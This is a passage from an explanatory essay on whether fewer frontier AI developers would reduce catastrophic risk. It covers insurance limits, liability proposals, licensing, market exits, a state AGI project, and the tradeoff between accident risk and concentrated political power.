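Insurers currently offer far less than $20 billion. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a republished Wall Street Journal report. Anthropic warned investors that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Many insurers are also withdrawing from smaller AI risks. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 US states, according to Bloomberg Law.

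Concentration makes these risks harder to insure. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400–500 million at one company, according to *The coverage gap*. They can't price the risk that a widely used model fails and causes thousands of claims at once. A merger would give a developer more assets to pay victims with, but if its customers all moved to one model, they would be more likely to suffer losses at the same time.

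Trout proposes that governments require the major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own together. Competing insurers might relax their safety demands to win customers, as the inspection stations did, but a single insurer would have no rivals. Joint ownership would also give each developer a stake in the others' safety, as American nuclear operators have. But the insurer would have almost no record of past catastrophes to base its prices on, and it would have little reason to prevent losses beyond the amount it covered. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, although he says it didn't fund the research.

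*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that when developers acknowledge catastrophic risks and adopt voluntary standards, they strengthen the case that those standards represent reasonable care, which courts could then hold them to. One careful company might therefore raise the legal standard for its rivals, and a merger could remove that comparison. But developers might respond by promising less. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protecting developers that accept private oversight from tort claims over misuse by their customers. This would weaken a deterrent against one route to catastrophe, so the oversight would have to be strict enough to replace it.

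Insurance can also affect executives personally. Most of DuPont's directors had retired or died before the company paid for its pollution. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, suggested that an insurer could in some cases refuse to cover executives' personal liability if someone had reported the safety problem internally. This would give executives more reason to act on such reports, but also to discourage staff from writing them.

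### Four ways to have fewer developers

A merger would end the race between the companies that merged, but the new company would still have a profit motive. It could combine their safety teams and would have more to lose from a disaster. But it would not have to slow down or spend its savings on safety, and it might use the combined computing power to get further ahead of the remaining rivals.

Licensing would make safety a condition of staying in the market. In November 2026, Amodei proposed letting regulators block the training or release of dangerous models, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. He also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a much more capable model to improve future ones, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports. If regulators could withdraw a developer's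 permission to operate, the developer would have future profits to protect, much as a bank does.

Strict rules cost small developers relatively more, so some might leave the market. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. In Tsoy's model, minimum safety rules raise investment, but very strict ones might drive the AI provider out of the market.

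Developers could also leave the market because they run out of money. The survivors would then tend to be the companies that raised the most capital or grew fastest, which need not be the most careful. A developer close to failure has little future profit to protect, and Trout thinks startups that fall behind may have to sell to owners who want faster growth. Engineers from developers that leave could join those that remain, because California law voids non-compete agreements. The number of companies might therefore fall without the total amount of work falling much.

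A state project would give officials control over decisions that investors and customers now influence. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that the US government might use the Defense Production Act to take over the computing power needed for the largest training runs, although experts dispute whether the law allows this. It recommends a board that can stop new training, emergency pauses that technical staff can trigger, and protection for dissenters. These safeguards would be especially important because the government would be both developer and regulator.

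*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. The partnership would have first claim on most advanced chips. The paper acknowledges that moving from perhaps four leading projects to perhaps one would concentrate power. The partnership also would not include China.

### The best case for each side

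Supporters of fewer developers can argue that each independent developer adds another chance of an irreversible mistake, and that racing makes such mistakes more likely. Evidence from protein research supports the claim about racing, and banks took more risk when competition reduced their future profits. With fewer developers, regulators could inspect each one more closely, and a leader with a secure advantage could slow down without being overtaken. The argument is strongest if developers' failures are mostly independent, foreign rivals are far behind, and a regulator ensures that the remaining developers use the extra time for safety.

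Opponents of consolidation can reply that a dominant developer would still ignore most of the harm to outsiders, and would have fewer rivals able to recognise a hazard it had missed or hidden. Boeing and Norfolk Southern had money for precautions they didn't take. Rules, inspections and liability can also apply to five companies, not just one. Their case is strongest if developers would probably all make the same mistake, or if consolidation would make foreign rivals hurry.

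Both sides can cite Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay, which suggests that a company with strong rivals can still choose to wait. Anthropic's stock offering may also have given it a reason to reassure investors. But according to Mathur, Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If the gap is three months, six weeks is almost half of it. Amodei also said voluntary action by individual companies would not be enough.

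### Accident risk and concentrated power

People who agree on all of these risks could still disagree about whether to have a single developer, because it might give a small group lasting political control and they may differ on how bad that would be. Suppose consolidation would cut the risk of an accidental catastrophe from 4.9% to 3%. Someone who thinks a takeover by such a group would be as bad as the catastrophe should accept consolidation only if it raises the chance of a takeover by less than 1.9 percentage points. Someone who thinks a takeover would be half as bad could accept an increase of up to 3.8 points.

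Better evidence about market structure could improve estimates of accident risk, but it can't determine how much people should value political freedom. Studies of airlines and hospitals also help little in estimating the chance that an AI firm takes control of a country, because no airline or hospital could have used its product to do that.
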